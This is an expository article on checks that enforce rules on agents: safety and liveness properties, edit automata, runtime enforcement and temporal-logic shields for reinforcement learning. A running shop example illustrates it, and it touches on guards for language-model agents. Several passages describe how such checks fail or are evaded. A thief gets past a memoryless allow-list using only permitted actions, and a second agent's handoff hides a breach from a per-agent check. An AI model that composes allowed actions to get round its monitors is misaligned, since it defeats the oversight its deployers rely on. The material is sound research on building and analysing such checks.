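# Checking Rules Step by Step or Over a Whole Plan: Blocked Plans and Loopholes in Safe Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents

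## Holding goods before paying: what a check can judge

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as a delivery robot or a language model that reads files and sends email through software tools. The people who deploy an agent usually want it to obey rules as it works, and many enforce those rules with a check, a separate program that examines the agent's actions and can intervene. Two research fields, runtime verification and safe reinforcement learning, study such checks. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes the first as the study of how to observe a running system and detect violations of its specification. In the second, an agent learns by trial and error while its designers try to keep its behaviour within limits.

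A check can examine one action at a time, a proposed plan of several actions, or the record of a whole task. The choice matters because an acceptable plan often includes a stage that would be unacceptable by itself. For example, a supermarket shopper spends most of the visit holding goods that belong to the store, which is acceptable because shoppers pay before they leave.

### Three rules for one shop

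Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, work through a small market of this kind. Their agent can take apples, pay for apples or do harmless things such as browse, and it must pay for whatever it takes. Add a door, so that the agent can also leave and come back, and let it wait. For simplicity, one payment settles everything the agent holds. The owner now has to write the rule in a form that a program can apply, and might try any of these:

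1. The agent never holds unpaid goods: $\Box\,\neg\text{unpaid}$.
2. The agent never leaves with unpaid goods: $\Box\,\neg(\text{outside} \wedge \text{unpaid})$.
3. The agent eventually pays for everything it takes: $\Box(\text{unpaid} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{paid})$.

The symbols come from temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "now or at some later moment". "Paid" means the agent owes nothing. A trace is the sequence of actions and states up to some moment. Three short traces are enough to show how the rules differ.

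| Trace so far | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take, pay, leave | broken at "take" | kept so far | nothing owing |
| take, leave | broken at "take" | broken at "leave" | payment outstanding |
| take, wait | broken at "take" | kept so far | payment outstanding |

Rule 1 gives the same answer for an honest purchase and a theft. A check that enforces it has to refuse the first "take". The agent could avoid this by paying first, and the market of Ligatti and colleagues accepts payment before or after the agent takes the goods. But if the till has to scan the apple before the agent can pay, no purchase is possible under rule 1.

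Rule 2 distinguishes the honest shopper from the thief, and a check can apply it at every step with a little memory of earlier actions. The action "leave" is the same in the first two traces, and only the actions before it differ. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses a two-state machine to stop a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The "file read" state has no transition for "send", so an attempt to send stops the program. The shop's machine has the states "owing" and "not owing". Taking an apple moves it to "owing", paying moves it back, and "owing" has no transition for "leave". If payments had to match the number of apples, the check would need a running count instead of one bit, but it still would not have to store the trace.

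Rule 3 comes closest to the agreement between a shop and its customers, but it is the hardest for a check to judge. After "take, wait" the agent may pay at the next step, and after "take, leave" it may walk back in and pay. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse the general form of this rule, "every request is eventually acknowledged", in a theory whose proofs they checked by computer. They show that any finite trace can be continued with nothing but requests, which breaks the rule, or with nothing but acknowledgements, which satisfies it. A monitor for the rule would therefore answer "unknown" for as long as it ran. This is true even after the agent has paid, since it may come back tomorrow, take another apple and never pay.

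### Safety, liveness and violations beyond repair

Rules 1 and 2 belong to one class and rule 3 to another. Leslie Lamport described the two classes informally in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the second precise alongside the first. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set $P$ of executions, those that comply. Write $uw$ for a finite trace $u$ followed by an infinite continuation $w$. The trace $u$ is an irreparable violation, or "bad prefix" in the formal literature, when no continuation can bring it back within the rule:

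$$\forall w:\; uw \notin P$$

A safety property is one that an execution can break only by passing through such a trace. Something bad happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can mend it. "Take, leave" is an irreparable violation of rule 2, because even an agent that returns and pays has still been outside with unpaid goods. A liveness property is one for which no finite trace is beyond repair:

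$$\forall u\; \exists w:\; uw \in P$$

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed rule can always be split into one of each. For example, the shop owner wants you to stay inside until you have paid, which rule 2 covers, and to pay, which rule 3 covers.

Whether holding an unpaid apple breaks a rule permanently depends on the rule's wording. Rule 1 contains the word "never", so the state after "take" breaks it permanently, whatever the agent does next. Under rule 3, the agent can still comply by paying later. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives monitors of business processes four verdicts for a rule: permanently satisfied, temporarily satisfied, temporarily violated and permanently violated. "Temporarily violated"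 means that the trace so far does not comply but some continuation of it would. Rule 3 is temporarily violated after "take" and temporarily satisfied after "pay". The cases that follow all concern transient violations, which are states that break a rule if judged alone but that later steps of the same plan do put right. "Temporarily violated" is a weaker condition, since it requires only that repair be possible.

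Three changes to the set-up would make rule 3 easier to check. The simplest is to have the task end. De Giacomo and colleagues work with finite traces because a business process, unlike an idealised operating system, finishes. Once it does, no further steps can follow, so every temporary verdict becomes final. If someone switches the shopper off after "take, wait", it has broken rule 3, but the verdict comes too late to prevent the violation.

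A deadline also helps. Schneider says that "nobody is denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, but becomes one if the rule sets a maximum waiting time. "Pay within ten steps of taking" works the same way, and an eleventh step without payment breaks the rule irreparably. Ligatti and colleagues class such bounded rules as part safety and part liveness. They judge each finite trace as if it might be complete, so an agent that has held a resource for eight steps is in violation but can still recover. The owner has to make up the ten-step limit, and a slow queue at the till could make an honest customer break it.

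The last change is to what can happen next. If the door locks behind the agent for good, "take, leave" irreparably breaks rule 3 as well as rule 2. If the door instead charges the agent's card automatically, the same two actions lead to a sale. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about programs that a preprocessor has altered to close every open resource before exit. A monitor built to rely on that alteration can let an open resource pass. Bollig likewise defines a monitor's verdict relative to what the monitored system can still do. A check with a poor model of the shop will therefore misjudge which violations can be repaired, even if its rule is correct.

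### How the agent chooses

The standard model of how an agent picks its actions in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function that assigns a number to each transition. In the shop, a state might be "in the aisle, holding one apple, owing for it". The action "pay" might lead to "owing nothing" with probability 0.98 and otherwise, when the terminal declines the card, leave the state unchanged. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state, and training aims to find the policy with the highest long-term reward. Because the next state depends only on the present state and action, the state must include everything from the past that still matters;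 *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as a summary of the decision-relevant history. The state must therefore include the debt. Checking rule 2 then requires no separate memory, because "outside and owing" is a fact about a single state. However, none of the process's components is a rule, so if the reward counts apples brought home and subtracts money spent, the best policy is to steal.

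### What a check knows, when it answers and what it can do

A step-level check decides whether the next action may go ahead, with or without memory of earlier steps. A plan-level check judges a proposed sequence of actions as a whole before it takes effect. A trajectory-level check applies to the whole trace of a task, or to its total cost. These labels combine three properties that can vary separately: how much of the trace is available to the check, when it gives its answer, and what it can do about a violation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) separates these properties in a framework for agents built on language models.

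In that framework, a check can use four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done. Ordinary access control uses only the identity and the type of action. Schneider's monitors can use the entire past, but not future steps or other runs the program might have taken. The shared record matters when agents divide the work. If one shopper takes the apples and hands them to another at the door, the second shopper's trace contains no "take". In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an adviser's agent at a financial firm reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, but their combined actions are a breach.

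When to run a check is a separate choice. A check that runs before an action executes can prevent a violation, while one that reads logs afterwards can only report it. Kaptein and colleagues prefer checking beforehand but note that logs may be all an organisation gets from an outside supplier's agent. A plan-level check runs earlier still, before the first action, and could approve "take, pay, leave" as a whole. But it approves only a proposal, and the payment terminal may decline the card after the agent has taken the apple.

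Descriptions of current tools make it easy to confuse how much of a task a check sees with when it runs. *AgentDoG2* (2026) contrasts a "step-level" guard (a component that allows or blocks a language-model agent's tool calls) with trajectory-level guards, which audit completed interactions. But the step-level guard also receives the whole history of the task, along with the proposed action. Near the end of a task, it has almost the same record as a trajectory-level guard, except for the outcome of the action it is judging. It also judges that action while there is still time to stop it.

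The simplest power a check can have is to halt the agent. Schneider proved that monitors with only that power can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues add the powers to suppress an action and to insert one, which together allow a monitor to hold an action back and release it later. The guards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a tool call, block it, or return corrective feedback, such as that the call lacks a required parameter; the agent then revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) includes interruption, rollback or recovery, and human override. Rollback works only before the commit point, when an effect becomes lasting or visible outside the system and the system can no longer simply undo it.

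### Paralysis and loopholes

A check can fail in two ways. One is paralysis, in which it blocks acceptable plans and the agent does not complete its task. Rule 1 in the shop causes paralysis because the check refuses "take", so the honest shopper never reaches the till and nobody buys an apple. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a system which blocks every task has no violations but also no useful output, so their objective maximises the value of completed tasks subject to a limit on expected violations. Schneider similarly observes that enforcing a stricter rule than the intended one never allows a forbidden run but may forbid acceptable runs too, and the strictest possible rule forbids all of them. A check is more permissive when it allows more acceptable behaviour.

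A loophole occurs when a check approves every action in a sequence that is unacceptable as a whole. Suppose the shop's check has no memory and uses a list of permitted actions. Customers may pick up apples and go home, so "take" and "leave" are both on the list. The thief can steal apples using only those two actions. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same pattern in office software, where reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but an external email sent after the read may leak the data.

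Ligatti and colleagues set two standards for enforcement mechanisms that bear on these failures. Soundness requires that everything the mechanism outputs obeys the rule, and transparency requires that the mechanism preserve the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. Both standards take the written rule as given, though it may not be the rule the owner needed. For example, a check that enforces rule 2 perfectly will still let an agent stand in the aisle all day holding the last apple.

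## A monitor that delays the purchase: edit automata

A monitor that can only halt a program, like Schneider's, can stop the thief at the shop door but cannot make anyone pay. Schneider shows the same weakness with a rule that a seller, once paid, may do nothing except provide the service. The monitor blocks every other action, but the seller can still keep the money without breaking the rule if it stops running.

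A monitor that can only halt the agent is limited because it has no information about what the agent will do next. Suppose a run that ends after "take" breaks the rule and a run that ends after "take, pay" does not. When the agent attempts "take", the monitor must either allow the action or halt the agent. If it allows the action, the agent might crash before paying, and the monitor couldn't correct the violation. So it has to halt the agent, which also prevents the honest purchase. Such a monitor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if every beginning of a compliant run is also compliant, and every non-compliant run can be rejected after finitely many steps. Rules that meet both conditions are safety properties.

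### Four machines

In 2003 Ligatti and colleagues asked what a monitor could enforce if it could do more than halt. They treat the monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program attempts and emits the actions that actually take place. They define four kinds:

- A truncation automaton passes an action or halts the program, like Schneider's monitor.
- A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue.
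- An insertion automaton can add actions of its own or halt the program, but cannot drop an action and carry on.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

To compare the machines, they define soundness and transparency formally. Let $u$ be the finite sequence of actions the program attempts, $M(u)$ the sequence the monitor emits, and $P$ the set of compliant sequences. Soundness requires $M(u) \in P$ for every $u$. Transparency applies only when $u$ already complies, and it has a strict and a lenient version.

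The strict version gives precise enforcement, in which actions pass in lockstep. If a run complies, the monitor must emit each of its actions, unchanged, before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues consider this the right standard for most interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. The lenient version gives effective enforcement, which requires only that the output be equivalent to the input:

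$$u \in P \;\Rightarrow\; M(u) \cong u$$

Which sequences are equivalent depends on the system. Closing a file twice may be the same as closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. Equivalent sequences must either all satisfy the rule or all violate it. A monitor that is sound but not transparent enforces a rule "conservatively". It can do that for any rule by emitting nothing, which in the shop would mean blocking every action.

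Two small examples show what suppression and insertion add. In the first, users must make an authenticated login, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the user has lost nothing, and if none follows, the automaton has emitted nothing illegal. In the second, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. An insertion automaton adds "show ticket to driver" whenever someone boards without having shown one. Neither automaton can enforce the other's rule. Suppression works on suspect actions that are unnecessary, and insertion works on required actions that are harmless to repeat.

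### The market machine, step by step

Buying apples needs both powers. In the market of Ligatti and colleagues, where payment may come before or after the apples, taking $n$ apples and then paying for them, take($n$), pay($n$), is equivalent to pay($n$), take($n$). (Rule 1, "never hold unpaid goods", would not fit this market, because it gives the two sequences different verdicts.) Their edit automaton emits a purchase only when both halves have arrived. These three runs show how it works:

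| Run | Agent attempts | Machine then stores | Machine emits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | take(2) | 2 apples, unpaid | nothing |
| A | pay(2) | nothing | take(2), pay(2) |
| B | pay(2) | payment for 2 | nothing |
| B | browse | payment for 2 | browse |
| B | take(2) | nothing | take(2), pay(2) |
| C | take(2) | 2 apples, unpaid | nothing |
| C | browse | nothing | a warning |
| C | pay(2) | payment for 2 | nothing |

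In Run A, the honest purchase that a halting monitor had to prevent, the machine suppresses "take" and stores the number of apples. When the matching payment arrives, it emits the two actions together. The transient violation never happens outside the machine, since the apples stay on the shelf until the agent has attempted to pay. The machine also blocks the theft "take, leave" by dropping "take" and replacing "leave" with a warning. As with a step-level check, the agent submits one action at a time and doesn't need to submit a plan, but the machine checks the purchase as a unit before any of it takes effect, as a plan-level check would.

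An insertion automaton cannot do this because it has no safe response when the agent pays first. If it halts at pay($n$), it may block a legal purchase, since take($n$) could come next. If it lets the payment through, the agent may do nothing more, and the market treats a payment without apples as an incomplete transaction. If it inserts take($n$) itself, the agent may then take the apples as well and end up with twice as many as it paid for.

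A suppression automaton cannot let take($n$) through, because payment may never come. If it drops the action or halts and payment does come, the purchase is lost, because the automaton cannot put the action back. An edit automaton can drop the action provisionally because it can insert the same action later.

Run C shows that the machine is stricter than the stated rule. The rule lets payment come any time after the apples are taken, but the machine aborts unless payment is the very next action. It allows browsing after a payment but not after a "take". Taking a second batch of apples before paying for the first also triggers the warning, so a shopper who tries to take several batches and pay at the end never buys anything. If the rule really allows later payment, run C complies and the machine is not transparent. If the rule requires immediate payment, the machine is right to abort, but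 the rule as stated leaves out that condition.

### Lockstep reaches only safety properties

The first central result of the 2003 report, Theorem 11, covers systems where any sequence of actions is possible. In such a system, an edit automaton can precisely enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property. The same is true of the other three machines, so being able to drop and insert actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules when actions must pass in lockstep.

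One direction of the proof constructs a monitor that lets each action through as long as the trace so far complies and halts just before the first action that would break the rule. If the rule is a safety property, every beginning of a compliant run also complies, so the monitor never interferes with a compliant run. On any other run, it outputs only a compliant beginning.

The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the rule is not a safety property, so that some trace $u$ breaks it but a longer trace $uw$ complies. Since any sequence is possible, the agent may stop after $u$, and a sound monitor must then change $u$ by dropping an action, inserting one or halting. But the agent may also continue with $w$, and lockstep then requires the monitor to have emitted all of $u$ unchanged. The monitor must process $u$ before it can detect whether the agent will continue, so it cannot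 meet both requirements. The halting monitor had the same problem, with "take" as $u$ and "pay" as $w$. Inserting a payment does not solve it, because the monitor's output would then differ from what the agent did.

A monitor working in lockstep can enforce more rules if some action sequences cannot occur in its environment. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can then let a non-compliant trace through if the run cannot end there and the monitor can compute a series of actions that would make the trace comply. Suppose an agent cannot end its run while it owes money, and the monitor has a payment card. The monitor can then let "take" through immediately. If the agent later attempts something that would make the violation irreparable, the monitor inserts the payment and halts the agent. The agent holds an unpaid apple for a while, but this is safe because the monitor can always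 complete the sale. Shields for learning agents get comparable information about what can happen next from a model of the environment.

### Any rule, if the monitor can wait

Theorem 13, the second central result, removes the lockstep requirement. It states that some edit automaton can effectively enforce any property on any system. The proof gives a recipe for building one. The machine stores the full sequence $u$ that the agent has attempted and the part $h$ that it has not yet emitted. When the agent attempts a new action $a$, the machine tests whether $ua$ complies:

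- If $ua \notin P$, it suppresses $a$ and adds it to $h$.
- If $ua \in P$, it emits all of $h$ followed by $a$, and empties $h$.

At every moment, the machine has emitted the longest compliant prefix of the agent's attempted actions, so its output always complies. If the whole run complies, the output is identical to the input, which is the strictest form of equivalence. The proof assumes only that a program can decide whether a finite trace complies, that doing nothing complies, and that every run eventually ends.

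An edit automaton can accept the slow shopper whom the market machine rejected. If the rule allows later payment, the automaton holds back "take" and "browse", then emits "take, browse, pay" when the payment arrives. But it delays everything the agent does between taking an item and paying for it, and it may need to store an arbitrarily long stretch of the run.

Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, report that they tried, as an exercise, to use this theorem to prove that the market machine enforces its rule, and failed. The machine that Ligatti and colleagues drew by hand is not the one that their proof constructs. The 2003 report also states the market rule only in English, so Bielova and Massacci had to write the formal version themselves, and they took immediate payment to be part of it. They then compared the outputs of the two machines:

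| Agent attempts | Hand-drawn machine emits | Constructed machine emits |
|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warning, take(2), pay(2) | nothing |
| take(1), pay(2), take(2) | warning | nothing |
| pay(1), browse, pay(2), take(2), browse | browse, warning | nothing |

The machines produce the same output for the legal purchase, apart from the order of its two halves. They differ on runs that contain a mistake. In the second row, the agent takes an apple, walks away without paying and then buys two apples properly. The hand-drawn machine emits a warning about the first apple and completes the purchase of the other two. The constructed machine emits nothing after the mistake, not even the valid purchase, because no later action can make the whole run comply.

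The hand-drawn machine also has faults. In the last row, the agent tries to pay for one apple, then pays for two and takes two. The second payment does not fit the stored one, so the machine drops both payments without a warning. It then treats the two apples as unpaid and aborts when the agent browses. Bielova and Massacci list this run as an unclear case because the English rule does not specify whether one payment may interrupt another.

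Both machines satisfy the definition of effective enforcement, which requires a monitor to preserve runs that comply from beginning to end but requires only legal output for all other runs. Theorem 13 therefore guarantees less than "any rule can be enforced" suggests, because agents make mistakes and an owner will usually want the rest of the task to be preserved when they do. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, reach a similar conclusion from an even looser definition. If deleting actions never counts as changing a run's meaning, a monitor that can suppress every action can enforce any rule that permits doing nothing, by emitting nothing. They argue that a practical monitor should remove only the actions that violate the rule and preserve the valid behaviour around them.

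### Runs that never end

A machine that holds actions until the trace complies could hold them forever if the run has no end. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extended the theory to such runs and found a class of rules that avoids the problem. They call a rule an infinite renewal property if an infinite run $w$ complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do:

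$$w \in P \iff \{u : u \text{ is a finite beginning of } w \text{ and } u \in P\} \text{ is infinite}$$

The monitor can release its stored actions whenever the run so far, including those actions, complies with the rule. A compliant run keeps reaching such points, so every action is eventually released. Edit automata can enforce every renewal property for which doing nothing complies and a program can decide whether a finite trace complies. Renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. Edit automata can also enforce slightly more than this, because if only one compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can emit that continuation itself.

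Rule 3, "the agent eventually pays for everything it takes", is a renewal property as long as one payment settles the whole debt. An infinite run complies if the agent keeps returning to a state in which it owes nothing, and the run up to each return also complies. An edit automaton can therefore enforce this rule, even though a monitor that only watches would output "unknown" forever. The automaton does not need to predict whether the agent will pay, because no apple leaves the shelf until the agent pays.

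Suppose instead that each apple needs its own payment, and a shopper takes apple 1, takes apple 2, pays for apple 1, takes apple 3, pays for apple 2 and goes on like this forever. It pays for every apple, but after the first step it always owes for at least one. The machine waits until nothing is owed, which never happens, so the shopper gets no apples. Ligatti and colleagues give this example in terms of opening and closing resources, and conclude that the general rule "close whatever you open" lies outside the renewal class.

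### When the agent needs the result

All these constructions assume that the agent keeps going while the monitor holds its actions. The monitor has to make each held action appear to have happened, and the agent has to choose its next action without seeing any real effect. The 2005 report notes that this fails for some actions. A monitor cannot hold back an email, wait for the agent to receive the reply, see whether the agent misuses it and then decide not to send the email, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

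Ligatti and Reddy reduce the problem to a program with two instructions, one that reads an input and one that prints it. If the monitor holds the first action until it sees the second, neither can proceed, because the program needs the input before it can print. The shop has the same problem if the till must scan an apple before the agent can learn the price and pay, because the machine keeps the apple on the shelf until the agent pays. The agent is paralyzed again, although Theorem 13 still holds in its own model, where actions return no results. Agents built on language models often face this problem, since they usually read the result of one tool call before choosing the next. Some recent systems stage a tool's effects so that the agent can see the result before the effects become permanent.

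Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, extend the model to include the results of actions. Their "mandatory results automaton" stands between the agent and the system that executes its actions. Each time it receives an action or a result, it must respond with either an action for the system or a result for the agent, so it cannot collect requests without responding. In one of their examples, the monitor receives a request to shut down the computer, asks the user for confirmation, and passes on the shutdown only if the user agrees. In another, it removes hidden files from a directory listing before the program sees the list. These monitors are stronger than truncation automata but weaker than edit automata, which can postpone a decision indefinitely. Ligatti and Reddy call such postponement normally unrealistic. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in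 a Mandatory-results Model*, showed that monitors that return results can still enforce more than the safety properties, including some liveness properties.

A monitor of this kind could handle the shop if it had the price of each apple. When the agent tries to take one, the monitor charges the agent's card, receives the receipt and only then passes on "take". If the agent later tries to pay, the monitor returns the stored receipt without charging again. But the agent then buys every apple it picks up, so it would lose money if it only wanted to inspect an apple and put it back.

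### Actions that the monitor does not control

A monitor also cannot prevent some actions. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues returned to the halting monitor and divided actions into those it can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One safety property they consider forbids a login for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. Another requires a delivery within three time units of each request, and a monitor cannot enforce it. After three ticks the delivery may still arrive in time, so the monitor has to let the run continue. If the delivery has not come by the fourth tick, that tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent it.

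Their general condition is that every violation must become irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent. If a finite automaton describes the rule, an algorithm can decide whether the rule meets this condition. The problem is PSPACE-complete, though, and so probably intractable for large automata. For rules written as context-free grammars, no algorithm can decide this in every case.

The rule "pay within ten minutes of taking" fails the condition, but "pay within ten steps" meets it if the monitor can prevent the agent's steps. Schneider had already noticed this difference between clock time and steps. Whether Rule 2, "never leave with unpaid goods", meets the condition depends on who controls the door, because a monitor that controls only the till can record a theft but cannot stop it.

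Khoury and Hallé extend the division to monitors that can edit. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Monitor can suppress it | Monitor can insert it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request |
| Observable | no | no | a clock tick |

The earlier results become special cases. If every action is suppressible, a monitor that must reproduce compliant runs exactly can enforce only the safety properties. If every action is controllable, it can enforce the renewal properties and the case with a single remaining continuation. If every action is merely observable, it can enforce only the rule that permits everything. Moving an action into a more controllable class never shrinks the set of enforceable rules.

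To hold an action and release it later, a monitor must be able both to block the action and to perform it itself. If payment requires the customer's PIN, the monitor can block the payment but cannot make it later on the customer's behalf. Delay can also change what an action does. By the time the monitor releases "take", another shopper may have the last apple. The market machine doesn't handle this case, because Ligatti and colleagues modelled a single agent and left out interference between several.

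Khoury and Hallé point out that a monitor can enforce a time-limited rule for releasing a resource only if every action between acquiring and releasing it is controllable. Suppose the agent takes an apple, emails its own owner to ask whether the price is acceptable, and then pays. The monitor is still holding "take" when the agent tries to send the email, and it cannot hold the email too, because the agent is waiting for the answer. If the designer allows reordering, the monitor can send the email before it releases "take", just as the market machine lets an agent browse after paying. The owner may then read that the agent has taken the apple while it is still on the shelf.

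## A shield that looks ahead: temporal-logic shielding

A monitor that blocks "take" until the agent pays prevents the transient violation, but it doesn't work when the agent has to scan the apple to learn its price. A shield lets the agent actually take the apple, as long as the agent can still pay or put it back afterwards. The shield's designer needs a model of the shop to work out whether the agent can.

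Most runtime enforcement uses only the trace and steps in when the trace is about to break the rule. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) warns that this may be too late for a learning agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so a check must keep it out of every state from which it can no longer stop in time. The paper's method computes those states in advance.

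### Turning the rule into a game

The construction has six steps:

1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic. It has to be a safety property, so rule 2 ("never leave with unpaid goods") qualifies and rule 3 ("eventually pay") does not.
2. An algorithm translates the rule into an automaton that reads the trace and enters an error state when the trace breaks the rule. For rule 2, this is the machine with the states "owing" and "not owing", plus an error state.
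3. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment, a second automaton that describes which observations can follow which actions. It can leave out the colour of the apples, but it must include everything relevant that the real shop might do.
4. The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment produces an observation that fits the model, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton reaches the error state.
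5. The algorithm finds the winning region $W$, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
6. The shield allows only actions that keep the game inside $W$.

If $g$ is the current game state, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta(g,l,a)$ the state that follows action $a$, the allowed actions are

$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$$

The fifth step is a backward search. It starts with the set $D_0$ of states that already break the rule and repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force the agent into the set:

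$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{g : \exists l\;\forall a\;\; \delta(g,l,a)\in D_i\}$$

When the set stops growing, the states outside it form the winning region. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the added states "dangerous" and note that the search takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield, computed from a combined game with 602 states, blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment,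 but the shield blocks it because of what could happen before the valve may close again.

A shield checks one step at a time, but whether it allows an action depends on every way the task could continue. It allows "take" if there is some acceptable way to finish from there, even if the agent does not intend to follow it. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and the observations so far, the agent would then face a non-zero chance of violation no matter what it did next. This guarantee is relative to the model, so a shield that interferes as little as its model allows can still block most of the actions the agent needs.

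### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, receives the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. If an agent is at the shop door with an unpaid apple, a pre-shield would omit "leave" from the list, while a post-shield would replace "leave" with another action, such as "wait" or "pay". In the basic construction, the post-shield picks an arbitrary allowed action, so the agent's owner might end up with a purchase that the agent never chose. To make unwanted replacements less likely, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

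A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but it complicates learning because the reward is for the substitute action, not the one the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues propose either punishing the agent for the unsafe choice or giving that choice the substitute's reward. With the second option, the agent may learn to choose unsafe actions routinely, which is harmless only while the shield is running.

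Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training, and later evidence supports this choice. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. The shielded agents did better during training in every setting. But in most settings their final policies behaved less safely than those of agents trained without a shield, even when the shielded agents had received negative rewards for blocked actions.

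The original 2017 experiments compared shielded and unshielded learning in four settings:

| Setting | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | Do not hit walls or a moving opponent; in one grid, do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | Only unshielded robots broke the rules; shielded ones tended to learn faster |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training; the shielded car never crashed |
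| The Atari game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface with enough oxygen and no divers | No violations with the shield, and about the same score |
| Water tank | The limits described above | Both kinds of agent found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

Under the bomb rule, a robot may cross a bomb, or even pause on one, provided it moves off in time, so the shield has to make sure that a way off remains open. Computing the shields took two seconds or less for the grid worlds and the car. The experimental conditions were favourable, since the grid-world shields used precise models of the environment and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the simulator. The experiments showed that a shield with a good model need not slow learning, but they did not test shields with rough models.

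### When the till may close

Suppose the shop closes at a fixed time, and staff then send everyone outside with whatever they are holding. Each action takes one step, and at each step the agent sees whether the till is open before it acts. Rule 2 stays the same throughout, and only the model of the shop changes:

| Model of the shop | When the shield allows "take" |
|---|---|
| Till always open | With two or more actions left before closing |
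| Till may close at any moment; shop accepts returns | With two or more actions left |
| Till may close at any moment; no returns | Never |
| Till never closed for more than three steps in a row; no returns | Always, if five or more actions are left |

In the first two models, the agent needs one action to take the apple and one to pay for it or put it back. In the third, an agent with a debt and one action left may find the till closed, and then nothing it does will help. With two actions left, the till may be closed both times. The backward search repeats this reasoning for every earlier step back to opening time, so every state in which the agent owes money counts as dangerous. The shield therefore blocks "take" even at opening time, when the till is open and closing time is hours away. It now treats the honest shopper exactly as rule 1 ("never hold unpaid goods") would, although the owner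 wrote the more lenient rule 2.

This result depends on the closing time. Without it, an agent with an apple it hadn't paid for could wait inside forever without breaking rule 2, so the shield would allow "take" even if the till never reopened.

A worst-case shield can block "take" even if the till stays open. In the Markov decision process for the shop, the terminal declines a card with probability 0.02. The shield ignores this probability and uses only the fact that a decline is possible, so the model includes a day on which every payment fails. If the shop refuses returns, the shield therefore blocks "take", even though with twenty attempts left and independent failures, the chance that all of them fail is about $10^{-34}$. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 review that this approach doesn't distinguish between likely and improbable events and may be overly conservative.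 Shields that tolerate a small risk avoid the problem but give a weaker guarantee.

In one of the review's demonstrations, a drone delivers a package past buildings while wind may push it off course. A shield that permitted no risk made the drone take a longer route, and the drone received a lower reward than it did under shields that permitted a little risk. But worst-case reasoning reduces performance little when a safe route to the goal exists. In another demonstration, the model treated a second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed. The shopper in the third model has no such safe route, because every purchase involves holding an unpaid apple.

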